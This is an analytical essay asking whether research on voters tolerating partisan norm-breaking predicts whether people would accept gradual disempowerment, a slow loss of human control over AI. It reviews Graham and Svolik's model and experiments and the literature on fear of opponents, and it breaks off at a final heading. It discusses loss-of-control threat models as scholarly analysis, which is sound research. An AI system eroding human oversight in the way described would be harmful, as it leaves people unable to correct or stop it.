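# Why tolerating partisan norm-breaking may be a poor guide to whether people will accept losing control over AI

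## The comparison between voters and AI users

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe involved one or more AI systems seizing control quickly. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any system to seize control, and each step may look like an ordinary improvement in cost or service.

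The argument starts from the premise that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep those people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions can manage without them, and that reason weakens. Elections and consumer choice may well survive, but institutions' dependence on people would do less to support them.

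Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts the scenario but summarises it fairly in *Why do we need social singularity?* In this summary, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. AI-generated material comes to shape how culture changes. Government becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens have no effective way to take part, and by then nobody can in practice reverse the process. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud, called it a slightly counterintuitive claim that humanity could lose control over its future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions. The idea has since spread beyond the specialist literature, and in October 2026 CBS News ran an article on it headlined *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest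 to stop*.

People can delegate to an AI system, letting it do or decide what they otherwise would have, without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. The paper defines permanent disempowerment by two conditions: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Voters' behaviour bears mainly on the second condition, because whether people could regain their influence depends partly on whether they would try while they still had the means.

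### Democratic backsliding

Democratic backsliding happens when the constraints that hold an elected leader to account are removed, usually step by step. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) gives Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela as examples of countries where leaders packed courts, rewrote electoral rules or captured independent media. These moves often break no written law. Norm-breaking is a single such move, in which a politician violates democratic principles such as fair elections, civil liberties or checks and balances. The incumbent is the officeholder who chooses to weaken the constraints.

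*Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik, 2019) examines the cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom every year, downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. Of the 197 downgrades, 88 came from takeovers by elected incumbents and 46 from military coups. Since the 2000s, incumbents have accounted for four out of every five democratic breakdowns. Their takeovers tend to run over several election cycles and follow constitutional procedure. A single measure is rarely an outright violation, but together the measures give the incumbent an electoral advantage.

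The voter comparison treats democratic backsliding as a precedent, a case in which people watched something they valued shrink and let it happen. A different literature, which includes von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), treats automation as one cause of democratic decline. The voter comparison could hold even if automation had never harmed any democracy.

### Whether slowness helps

If people lose influence gradually over many years, they should have time to notice, object and reverse course, whereas a sudden takeover would leave them none. Jedlička argues along these lines. He observes that the gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback, but all of it reinforces the risk. They leave out social conflict and negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that checks it. He finds it implausible on political, sociological, economic and psychological grounds that societies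 would fail to reflect on what was happening to them. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

Corrections of this sort do happen, at least on a small scale. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments company Klarna handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. But Klarna was in a good position to correct itself because it bore the consequences of its own mistake.

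The record of voters gives reason to doubt that people would stop a loss of control over AI just because it happened slowly. Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary for two terms by the time Freedom House downgraded the country to Partly Free in 2019. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had led Turkey for more than a decade before its rating fell to Not Free in 2018. Opposition parties and the press objected loudly throughout, and Svolik concludes that voters in both countries had "ample opportunity" to see what their leaders were doing and to remove them. Indifference to democracy does not seem to explain the outcome either. Through the 2000s, while Hugo Chávez was becoming the model of a Latin American authoritarian populist, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed with statements such as that democracy is the best system of government despite its problems. Svolik's explanation is that voters will trade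 democratic principles for partisan interests when an election makes them choose between the two. He and his collaborators tested this by asking people to choose between invented candidates.

This shows that slowness doesn't guarantee correction, but not that correction usually fails. Svolik's count starts with countries that Freedom House had already downgraded. Where voters removed a would-be autocrat early, there may have been no downgrade to record, so we can't infer much from the figures about how often voters step in.

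### The argument in steps

Nobody appears to have published the voter comparison as a complete argument. Reconstructed from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. People value democracy.
2. They nevertheless trade some of it away for other goods when they have to choose.
3. Each trade costs little, but the losses accumulate until they are hard to undo.
4. People also value control over AI, meaning their ability, alone or together, to set what AI systems are used for, to check them, and to change or stop them.
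5. So people will trade that control away too, and those losses will accumulate in the same manner.

Svolik's work supports the first three steps, with the qualification just given. The fourth is a separate claim about what people want, which no study of elections can establish. The fifth is the inference by analogy.

The argument does not require anyone to want machines in charge. In the literature on democratic backsliding, punishment means withdrawing a vote or other support because of a violation. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, a public that does not punish violations need not oppose democracy. Likewise, people who keep delegating to AI could be sincere when they tell a pollster that humans should stay in control.

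The argument is probably weakest at the phrase "other goods" in the second premise. Svolik already uses "partisan interests" broadly, to cover loyalty to a party or leader in some countries and a stake in particular economic and social policies in others. The comparison with AI users needs an even broader category. A voter who forgives her party's gerrymander may care more about keeping its rivals out of office than about anything else in politics, whereas someone who lets an AI system answer her email saves twenty minutes. The argument treats both as the same kind of trade, in which an immediate, concrete benefit outweighs a share in a more abstract good. If voters tolerate norm-breaking because of something specific to partisanship, then the second premise is true only of partisan goods and the fifth step does not follow.

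### Whose control

The fourth premise also doesn't specify which people are supposed to have control. Chin and colleagues complain that even long discussions of losing control to AI seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. By this definition, a shepherd controls the flock even though a dog does the herding. The definition also covers more than control over AI. If an AI fault stops the trains and the members of a government cannot meet, the government has lost some control even though no machine has gained any. For every claimed loss, Chin and colleagues ask who has lost control and at what level, because someone can lose minor, operational control and keep the control that matters.

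The smallest scale they consider is the individual. In one experiment they cite, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. They then solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. These participants had lost some of their own ability to reach a goal, which differs from losing a say in how society uses AI.

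The next scale is the coordinated group, which ranges from small firms to nation-states and the international system. A comparison with voters needs to separate organisations from states. An organisation such as Klarna can hire, fire and reverse a purchase. A state can do much more, and it can gain control while its people lose it, for instance when those in power use AI to restrict what citizens may say. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one supplier could take control away from a great many firms at once.

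Chin and colleagues place gradual disempowerment at the scale of humanity as a whole. They describe it as an accumulation of local delegations, often rational ones, at every smaller scale. A person or an organisation steers towards a goal through a control loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. Humanity as a whole has no designed control loop, no central authority and no explicit objectives.

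So a loss of control at one scale may not show up at another. An office worker who hands her correspondence to an AI system can take it back tomorrow, and in that sense she has given up nothing. If nearly everybody does the same and employers reorganise around it, taking it back may become impractical for everyone, though no one chose that outcome. Voting is different because a ballot is already a choice about who will hold power over the state.

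### Which differences count

Philosophers call the familiar half of an analogy the source and the half under inquiry the target. Here voters are the source and people using AI are the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives good reasons not to judge such an argument by counting resemblances, since some similarities and some differences are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard in 1966. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over, and the analogy fails once somebody shows that an essential part of that causal connection is missing from the target. For example, physicists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. This analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid,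 is not conserved.

The Encyclopedia objects that what counts as essential depends on the analogy's purpose, and turns to a later proposal by Paul Bartha that accounts for this. Under his proposal, one first spells out the connection in the source, link by link, and then checks for critical disanalogies, meaning anything the connection relies on that the target lacks.

A difference between two cases can also make the conclusion of an analogy more likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was a better candidate for life then because cold makes survival harder.

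The argument about voters is roughly that an incumbent's supporters can see him break a norm, but to punish him they would have to help a rival group whose victory they fear. The platform gap, meaning the distance between what the two candidates offer, determines how much they would give up by switching. If that is more than the norm is worth to them, they keep supporting him, and he has room to go further. A difference between voters and AI users matters to the argument only if it breaks a link in this causal chain, so it is irrelevant that, for example, one group marks ballots and the other types into a chat window.

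A critical disanalogy does more damage to an argument with a stronger conclusion. The Encyclopedia distinguishes analogies that make a hypothesis worth investigating from analogies that raise its probability. The voter comparison can probably justify investigating whether people would fail to correct a slow loss of control even if one or two steps in the mechanism don't apply to AI, but nearly the whole mechanism must carry over for it to support a forecast that they will fail.

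Four differences do bear on the mechanism. Voters who excuse their own side usually fear the other one, but a person deciding whether to use an AI system has no obvious opposing side to keep out. An incumbent chooses democratic backsliding, whereas people may gradually lose control over AI through many separate decisions that are not aimed at giving it up and that, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, could each be reasonable. AI users mostly gain the convenience of saving time, effort or money, which may not move people as partisanship does. Hungarian and Turkish voters could read about what their leaders were doing, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), decreases in human control over AI may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority.

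These differences may not all have the same effect. AI users have no feared opponent, so they give up less by insisting on control, which should make correction easier. But because there is also no incumbent, they may have trouble finding anyone to demand control from.

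## How voters come to tolerate norm-breaking

### The price of switching

Whether these differences matter depends on what stops voters from punishing their own side. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) built a small mathematical model of how voters choose between a norm-breaker and his rival, and tested it on Americans.

The model treats policy as a line running from left to right. Each voter has an ideal policy x somewhere on the line, and each candidate has a platform p. Voters disagree about policy, but all of them would prefer candidates to respect democratic norms. A voter's payoff from a candidate is

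payoff = −a(x − p)² − dM

where M is 1 if the candidate breaks democratic norms and 0 otherwise. The weight a measures how much the voter cares about policy, and d measures how much she minds the violation. Because the distance between x and p is squared, each further step from her ideal costs her more than the one before. If the election turns on several issues, she adds up her losses on all of them.

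Suppose the candidate on the right, with platform p₁, breaks a norm and the candidate on the left, with platform p₂, does not. A voter still supports the norm-breaker if

−a(x − p₁)² − d > −a(x − p₂)²

Multiplying out the squares and collecting the policy terms on one side gives

2a × (p₁ − p₂) × (x − m) > d

where m is the midpoint between the two platforms. The left-hand side is the price of switching, meaning what the voter would lose on policy by voting for the rival. The right-hand side is what she loses by putting up with the violation. The swing voter is the one for whom the two are equal, and she sits at

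m + d / (2a × (p₁ − p₂))

If neither candidate breaks a norm, the swing voter sits at the midpoint between their platforms. If the candidate on the right breaks one, the swing voter's position moves to the right, and that candidate loses everyone between the midpoint and the new position. If the candidate on the left breaks the norm instead, the swing voter's position moves the same distance to the left. Voters between these two positions choose whichever candidate respects the norms, and Graham and Svolik call them "democracy first" voters. Everyone further out is a "policy first" voter, who sticks with the nearer candidate even if that candidate breaks a norm. The platform gap, p₁ − p₂, is in the denominator of the distance the swing voter moves, so a wider gap leaves fewer democracy-first voters.

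### A worked example

In a simple example, voters' ideal points are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a and d both equal 1. The candidates are at −1 and 1, so the platform gap is 2 and the swing voter is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 from the midpoint. Voters between −0.25 and 0.25, a quarter of the electorate, always choose the democratic candidate. If the candidate at 1 breaks a norm, his vote falls from 50 to 37.5 percent.

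If the candidates move to −0.25 and 0.25, the gap between them falls to 0.5. The swing voter is then 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 from the midpoint, at the end of the line. That voter is indifferent, and everyone else chooses the democratic candidate over the norm-breaker.

A voter at 0.6 behaves differently in the two elections, though she cares about democracy equally in both. In the first, she would lose 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4 on policy by switching but loses only 1 from the violation, so she stays with the norm-breaker. In the second, she would lose only 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 by switching, so she switches.

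In this model, with a and d held fixed, tolerance depends on the platform gap. But halving d would have the same effect as doubling the gap, because the swing voter's position depends only on d divided by the product of a and the gap. Someone who saw only the election results couldn't tell whether voters cared little about democracy or would have to give up a lot on policy to defend it.

Fewer voters also punish norm-breaking when the electorate is polarized, because most sit near the two ends of the line and few are left in the middle band. Voters are also less likely to punish it when their opinions on different issues all favour one candidate. Switching would then mean losing on every issue, whereas a voter who agrees with one candidate on tax and the other on immigration would lose on one issue and gain on the other.

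Voters in the model oppose the rival only because his platform is further from their own preferences, not because they hate his party. Real voters may also fear that their opponents will break the rules first, and some value democracy only for its results, but the model includes neither motive.

### Leaders who raise the price

Graham and Svolik's model takes the candidates' platforms as given. But in his account of democratic backsliding, Svolik argues that incumbents can make voters give up more in order to punish them. Chávez, Orbán and Erdoğan each turned simmering social tensions into the main political conflict. A Venezuelan who wanted more redistribution then had to choose between an increasingly authoritarian president who offered it and an opposition that claimed to be more democratic but offered less of it.

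In 2016 Svolik asked a representative sample of Venezuelans to choose between two invented candidates, a leftist who would keep the country's heavily biased electoral commission and a rightist who would appoint an independent one. A narrow majority chose the rightist, but most respondents on the left chose the leftist. This fits the argument, but people on the left would usually prefer a leftist anyway, so the comparison alone does not show how much the commission mattered to them.

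An older case suggests that people may tolerate norm-breaking for reasons other than party loyalty. In March 1966 Gallup asked Argentines whether it would be good or bad for the government to ban Peronists from future elections. The most educated respondents opposed the ban least, although educated people in Argentina, as elsewhere, generally expressed more support for democracy. Svolik, drawing on the political scientist Robert Dahl, attributes this to their economic interests. Peronism stood for redistribution and labour, and better-educated Argentines were better off.

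### The experiment

To measure how much voters would give up for democracy, Graham and Svolik had to vary norm-breaking separately from everything else about a candidate. In August and September 2018, they ran a nationally representative survey of 1,691 American voters. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. Every candidate had an age, gender, race, profession, length of experience, party, one economic policy and one social policy. Respondents had rated all the policies one to three weeks earlier, so Graham and Svolik knew how close each candidate's policies were to each respondent's views.

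In four of the choices, both candidates had a dull item in their records, such as serving on a committee that schedules the legislature's sessions. In another seven, one candidate had a violation in place of the dull item, such as supporting fewer polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or saying that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The remaining five choices served as extensions and checks. Graham and Svolik avoided loaded words such as "gerrymandering" and chose the incremental violations that make up backsliding rather than anything resembling a coup.

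Violating a norm lowered a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 percentage points, from 50 to 38.3 percent, which would be enough to lose most close elections. The loss ranged from about 10 points for calling for a ban on extremist rallies to 16 for wanting to prosecute journalists. But respondents punished candidates more heavily for a conviction for underpaying taxes, which reduced their share by about 21 points, and for reports of several extramarital affairs, which reduced it by about 17.

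Voters who saw little policy difference between the candidates did most of the punishing. In an electorate of only these centrists, a violation would have lost a candidate 12.9 points. Among voters who strongly favoured one candidate's policies, it would have lost 3.0, though the margin of error on that figure includes zero. "Centrist" here refers to where a voter stands between two particular candidates, so the same respondent could be a centrist in one match-up and an extremist in the next. It therefore seems unlikely that centrists are simply people who care more about democracy. Svolik notes that, by conventional survey measures, strong partisans value democracy at least as much as moderates do.

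The experiment also tested the effect of the platform gap directly. Each policy area had four positions running from very liberal to very conservative, so the average gap between two candidates could range from 0 to 3. Graham and Svolik (2019) report in their appendix that candidates lost 15.9 points for a violation when the gap was 0, 11.3 when it was 1.5, 3.5 when it was 2, and 0.2 when it was 3. The estimates for the widest gaps are imprecise, but punishment also declined as the gap grew in a regression across all the match-ups.

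The figure for a gap of zero fits the simplest version of the model less well. In that version, a voter who sees no gap gives up nothing by switching, so every such voter would desert the norm-breaker. In the experiment, about a third of respondents still chose him. Some may have preferred his party or his profession, and others may not have read closely. Graham and Svolik allow for this by adding a random term to each voter's payoff, so that a better candidate is more likely to win her vote but never certain to. Even so, differences in policy can't account for all the tolerance they found.

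### Party loyalty and the double standard

Party accounts for some of the rest. When a Democrat faced a Republican and neither had broken a norm, 63.1 percent of Graham and Svolik's respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate had broken a norm, 54.8 percent still did. The violation therefore drove away only 13.1 percent of those who would otherwise have backed their own party's candidate, compared with 34.1 percent of those who would otherwise have backed the other party's candidate when he broke a norm.

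Strong partisans start out more attached to their candidate, so more of them would have to defect to defeat him, but fewer do. They also judge the other party more harshly for the same behaviour. Graham and Svolik measure this bias as b, the fraction by which voters discount a violation when the norm-breaker belongs to their own party. If b were 0, voters would punish both parties equally, and if it were 1, they would punish only their opponents. Graham and Svolik estimate that b is 0.48, a discount of about half.

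This discount differs from the platform gap, which may lead voters to tolerate a violation they mind as much as anyone because punishing it would mean giving up too much on policy. The discount makes them mind the violation less to begin with. It appears even in primaries, where voters give up less by switching candidates because the same party wins either way. Respondents punished candidates somewhat more in contests within one party (13.3 points) than in contests between parties (10.4 points), but they remained more lenient towards candidates of their own party. Most states also keep the other party's supporters, who would punish a norm-breaker most, out of a primary.

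Policy may still matter more than the party label. Graham and Svolik estimated that democracy accounted for 18 percent of the weight in their respondents' choices, party for 22 percent, economic policy for 27 percent and social policy for 33 percent. *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?* (Coppock, Blyth and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 243 such experiments from 52 countries and also found that partisans typically preferred a candidate from the other party who shared their policy views to one from their own who didn't. If people tolerate norm-breaking largely to get policies they want, they are making a more ordinary kind of trade than if they do it out of loyalty, which makes their behaviour a slightly better guide to whether people will accept losing control over AI.

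### Realistic elections

Random assignment produced some odd candidates, such as very liberal Republicans, and many pairs who agreed on policy. Graham and Svolik therefore narrowed the data in steps. Keeping only contests between a Democrat and a Republican reduced the average punishment from 11.7 to 10.4 points. Removing pairs with identical policy platforms reduced it to 7.3 points, and requiring the Republican to be to the right of the Democrat on both economic and social policy reduced it to 3.5.

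The 95 percent confidence interval for that last figure runs from −2.6 to 9.5, so it is consistent with no punishment and with nearly as much as in the full experiment. If the estimate is right, a violation would rarely change who won. Each defector takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the result would change only where the winning margin was below about 7 points. Margins were that small in 5.1 percent of districts for the House of Representatives in 2016 and 15.2 percent in 2018. *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?* (Scoggins, 2022) raises a similar concern about this whole line of research. When the experiments are pooled, respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour, but the average obscures an important subset of contests.

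Each choice in Graham and Svolik's experiment also involved a single violation by a fictional politician. The results show how voters respond to one step of backsliding, but not whether they would tolerate a tenth step by a politician who had already taken nine.

### Whether voters recognise violations

People might fail to punish norm-breaking because they don't see anything wrong with it. Graham and Svolik checked this before their experiment by asking its respondents to rate how democratic they considered a list of practices from "around the world". On a scale from 0 to 1, the practices that later appeared as violations received average ratings between 0.25 and 0.35, with cutting polling stations in opposition areas rated lowest and ruling by executive order highest. The researchers reached essentially the same conclusions when they replaced their own classification of violations with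 each respondent's ratings.

Most respondents could therefore recognise these practices as undemocratic when nobody's party was involved, so widespread ignorance is a poor explanation, at least in the American experiment. They might still not see the practices that way in the middle of a campaign, with their own candidate explaining why the measure was necessary. People may also disagree about what democracy requires. *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* (Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen, 2025) uses a candidate-choice experiment in Poland to examine how such disagreements affect whether voters recognise a transgression and, as a result, how they vote.

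### An assault in Montana

Graham and Svolik ran a further test using a real election, the May 2017 special election for Montana's only House seat. On the evening before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian* who had been asking him about health care. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. By then election officials had received more than 90 percent of the absentee ballots, so most absentee voters had voted without knowing about the assault, while those who voted in person could take it into account.

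Graham and Svolik compared how the Republican vote had changed since the 2016 House election among absentee and election-day voters. They used the change among absentee voters to estimate how the vote would have changed without the assault, and attributed any further change among election-day voters to the assault. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In 87 precincts across five counties, the assault reduced Gianforte's share of the two-party election-day vote by an estimated 3.6 percentage points. He still won the election, 50.2 to 44.1 percent.

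The loss depended heavily on how Republican the precinct was. The estimates imply that the assault reduced his support among election-day voters by about 8 points in a precinct that had split evenly in 2016, and by almost nothing where three-quarters had voted Republican. This difference is more robust than the average loss. In Graham and Svolik's appendix, the average loss is no longer detectable once they drop their control variables, such as voters' average age, but the difference between moderate and strongly Republican precincts remains. It also remains when they keep only precincts where absentee and election-day voters had shifted similarly between 2014 and 2016.

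The Montana case is better evidence about partisanship than about democracy. Graham and Svolik treat the assault as a sign of disrespect for a free press, or at least of unfitness for office, but many voters may have seen it simply as violence. The data are also by precinct, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds. Still, the assault was public, shocking and impossible to mistake for a technical change to the rules, and it seems to have made little difference in strongly Republican precincts.

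### Ballots with several races

Newer experiments give more reason for hope. Most American voters fill in a ballot with several races, whereas respondents in the earlier studies decided one race at a time. Huang, Lovett and Helmke, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, varied the number of races and found that the total punishment for antidemocratic candidates was 11 percent with one race on the ballot and 17.9 percent with several, an effect they call "democratic balancing". The increase was largely consistent across candidate platforms and kinds of violation, and data from the 2022 midterm elections suggested the same effect.

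Graham and Svolik's model doesn't predict this. If a voter added up her payoffs race by race, a second race would give her no reason to decide the first one differently. Perhaps each further win for her party is worth less to her than the last, so she is more willing to give one up. A conference summary of similar work, *Ticket Splitting to Support Democracy*, suggests that moral licensing or balancing plays a part, meaning that a voter who has been loyal to her party in one race may feel freer to desert it in another.

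Huang and colleagues made the elections in their study more realistic, as did Graham and Svolik. More realistic candidates reduced voters' punishment of norm-breaking, while a more realistic ballot increased it. The 3.5-point figure is therefore better read as a warning about polarized contests than as a settled measure of how much Americans will do for democracy.

### Terms of the model and their counterparts in AI

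Graham and Svolik's work concerns elections, so any application to AI is an inference. The part that applies most easily is the idea that voters give something up when they switch sides. A person who could save time by letting an AI system handle a task can be thought of as weighing the time saved against whatever control she gives up, and the more time she saves, the more control she may be willing to lose. If she makes many such choices, she might also do something like democratic balancing, accepting convenience in most of them and insisting on control in a few.

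The model fits AI less well in two ways. Voters want different policies, so a norm-breaking candidate always faces people who would have voted against him anyway, and a modest number of defectors from his own side can tip the result. But nearly everybody likes to save time, so convenience gives people no reason to oppose an AI system the way a left-wing voter opposes a right-wing candidate. Voters also judge norm-breaking by their own party more leniently, which has no obvious equivalent with AI. If that leniency explains much of their tolerance, findings about voters will tend to overstate how readily people would give up control over AI.

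| Term in the model | What it means for voters | Counterpart for people using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal policy (x) | The policy a voter wants most | None, as far as convenience goes. Nearly everybody prefers more of it, so there is no left and right |
| Platform (p) | The policies a candidate offers | The time, effort and money that each way of doing a task requires |
| Platform gap (p₁ − p₂) | How far apart the candidates' policies are | The extra convenience of the option that gives up more control |
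| Weight on policy (a) | How much a voter cares about policy | How much a person cares about convenience |
| Norm-breaking (M) | Whether a candidate violates democratic principles | How much control over AI a particular use gives up, which may be very little |
| Weight on democracy (d) | How much a voter minds a violation | How much a person minds losing control over AI. The estimates for voters don't reveal its size |
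| Discount for one's own party (b) | How far a voter excuses her own side | None that is obvious, though some customers may be loyal to an AI company |
| Rival candidate | The person who takes office if enough voters switch | No opposing side. The alternative is another tool, a human worker or doing the task oneself |
| Swing voter | A voter for whom the price of switching equals the harm of the violation | A person for whom the convenience exactly makes up for the lost control |
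| Lost vote share | Defections that can remove a candidate on election day | Lost customers or users, with no fixed day or threshold that removes anybody from power |

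## Whether there is an opposing side to fear

People who use AI usually have no opposing side to fear. It isn't obvious that this helps them keep control over it, because although fear of an opposing side can lead people to tolerate norm-breaking in politics, the opposing side also helps to stop it.

### What an opposing side does

An opposing side gives voters a reason not to punish norm-breaking by their own party, since doing so would help a party whose platform they like less. People who expect their opponents to break the rules at the first opportunity may also want their own side to do it first. And politicians can blame the other side for their own norm-breaking, as when one who weakens the courts tells his supporters that the other party forced him to.

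But an opposing side also wants the incumbent's job, so it has a strong reason to look for violations and publicise them. If it expects to return to office, it can threaten to answer each violation with one of its own. People using AI who have no opposing side would lack these protections as well as the pressures.

### Striking first

Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, tested whether people excuse norm-breaking because they expect the other side to do it first. In an essay of the same title about the research, they trace the idea to the "security dilemma" in international relations, in which each side fears an attack and so has a reason to attack first. They suspected that American partisans faced a "subversion dilemma", in which people who would like to keep democracy agree to weaken it before their opponents can.

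The researchers began with a survey of 1,973 partisans. Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated the other side's willingness to undermine democracy, and by similar amounts. The more willing people thought their opponents were, the more willing they were themselves. This remained true after the researchers accounted for how strongly people identified with their party, how extreme their policy views were and how much they disliked the other side. But a survey can't show which attitude causes the other, and people who are ready to break rules may assume that others are too.

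Two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, addressed that problem. The researchers asked partisans seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy and, after each answer, told some of them what surveys of the other side had found. Those who were told thought better of their opponents. They also became more committed to democratic norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who break them.

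Braley and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but their results fit an assurance game better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so learning that the other side means to play fair gives no reason to do the same. If such news changes people's behaviour, they probably prefer to keep the rules as long as others do, which makes the situation an assurance game. Reassurance can solve an assurance game, but solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for example by penalising cheats.

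### How well the finding holds up

*Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* (Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, 2025) repeated the test in Germany, where several parties compete and it is less clear who a voter's opponents are. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms averaged 0.25 in the control group and 0.19 among people who received the correction. The standardised effect was 8 percent larger than in the original study.

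Other researchers doubt that correcting people's beliefs about the other party does much good. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, surveyed 9,810 Americans repeatedly over a year. According to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), a summary from the journal *PNAS Nexus*, a person's estimate of how far the other party supported undemocratic practices or violence often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points between surveys, while hostility towards that party stayed fairly steady. Dias and colleagues infer that people hold these beliefs too weakly for them to cause significant hostility. They also think that, for many people, ordinary drift in opinion would outweigh any correction within a month.

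They then pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. Finally, they ran their own experiments with 2,846 participants. Corrections changed people's beliefs about the other party but had no consistent effect on their animosity or their support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, had reached much the same conclusion about violence and undemocratic practices.

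Much of this disagreement may be about how long the effect lasts. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short treatments, including the correction Braley and colleagues had designed, on 32,059 American partisans. The correction lowered support for undemocratic practices by 5.76 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other treatment. Untreated participants averaged 26.5, so this was a fall of about a fifth, not far from the German result. But when the researchers surveyed some of the participants again two weeks later, the treatments that had reduced this support retained on average only 7 percent of their effect. If the correction faded at that rate, its effect was by then about 0.4 points.

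The megastudy also suggests that fearing the other party is different from disliking it. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, and a treatment's effect on one poorly predicted its effect on the other. However, treatments that reduced animosity tended to make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates.

One result from Dias and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea of striking first. They showed some participants false figures that made the other party look worse than the participants had thought. Participants believed the figures but became no more willing to support undemocratic practices. If fear of the other side were a powerful motive, their support should have risen. On balance, expecting the other side to cheat probably makes people somewhat more willing to excuse cheating by their own, but the evidence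 doesn't show that this is the main reason they excuse it.

People's fears of the other party may also be partly justified. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* points out that Democrats who watched Republicans storm the Capitol had good reason to suspect that some Republican voters held antidemocratic values. Even if only one party had such attitudes, each could come to suspect the other and start a downward spiral.

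### The hopeful argument

Applied to AI, these findings suggest the following argument.

1. Voters excuse norm-breaking partly because they fear the opposing side.
2. People who use AI have no opposing side to fear.
3. They therefore have one reason fewer to excuse a loss of control.
4. Nothing else pushes them to excuse it strongly enough to make up for this.
5. So people will excuse lost control over AI less readily than voters excuse norm-breaking.

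The studies of partisans give the first step moderate support. The rest is inference, since none of them concerned AI.

The closest thing to a direct test of the third step went against it. In one treatment, Voelkel and colleagues had participants read that their own party dominated American politics and would keep doing so for the foreseeable future. If people excuse norm-breaking because they fear losing power, this should have made them stricter. Instead, their support for undemocratic practices rose. Three other treatments also backfired, and because different political groups were responsible in each case, Voelkel and colleagues doubt there was a single cause. The dominance treatment also addressed only the fear of losing elections, whereas the successful correction addressed the fear that the other side would break the rules. Even with these caveats, the result shows that removing a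 threat doesn't reliably make people less tolerant of norm-breaking.

Fear of a rival may make people value constraints more, since someone who expects the other party to govern again has a selfish motive for keeping the courts independent. *It's Not Just Trump* reports that Americans of both parties support norm violations more when their own president is in office, and that the gap between the parties grew during both the Obama and the Trump administrations. One explanation the article considers is that memories of the other party's president fade. Another is that the president's supporters become frustrated with the checks that stop him from getting things done. In neither case would people be excusing violations out of fear. The second explanation could apply to AI with little change, since human checks slow AI down too.

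The fourth step is also open to doubt, because people may give up the power to replace someone merely because they like what he does. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a model by Luo and Przeworski in which voters care about democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with a better one. If the incumbent is close to what they want and his challengers are usually worse, they have little use for that power, and they keep supporting him while he tilts elections in his favour, until he is almost impossible to remove. Similarly, a person who thinks an AI system will always do a job better than any replacement may see little point in keeping the ability to replace it.

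### A person, a firm and a state

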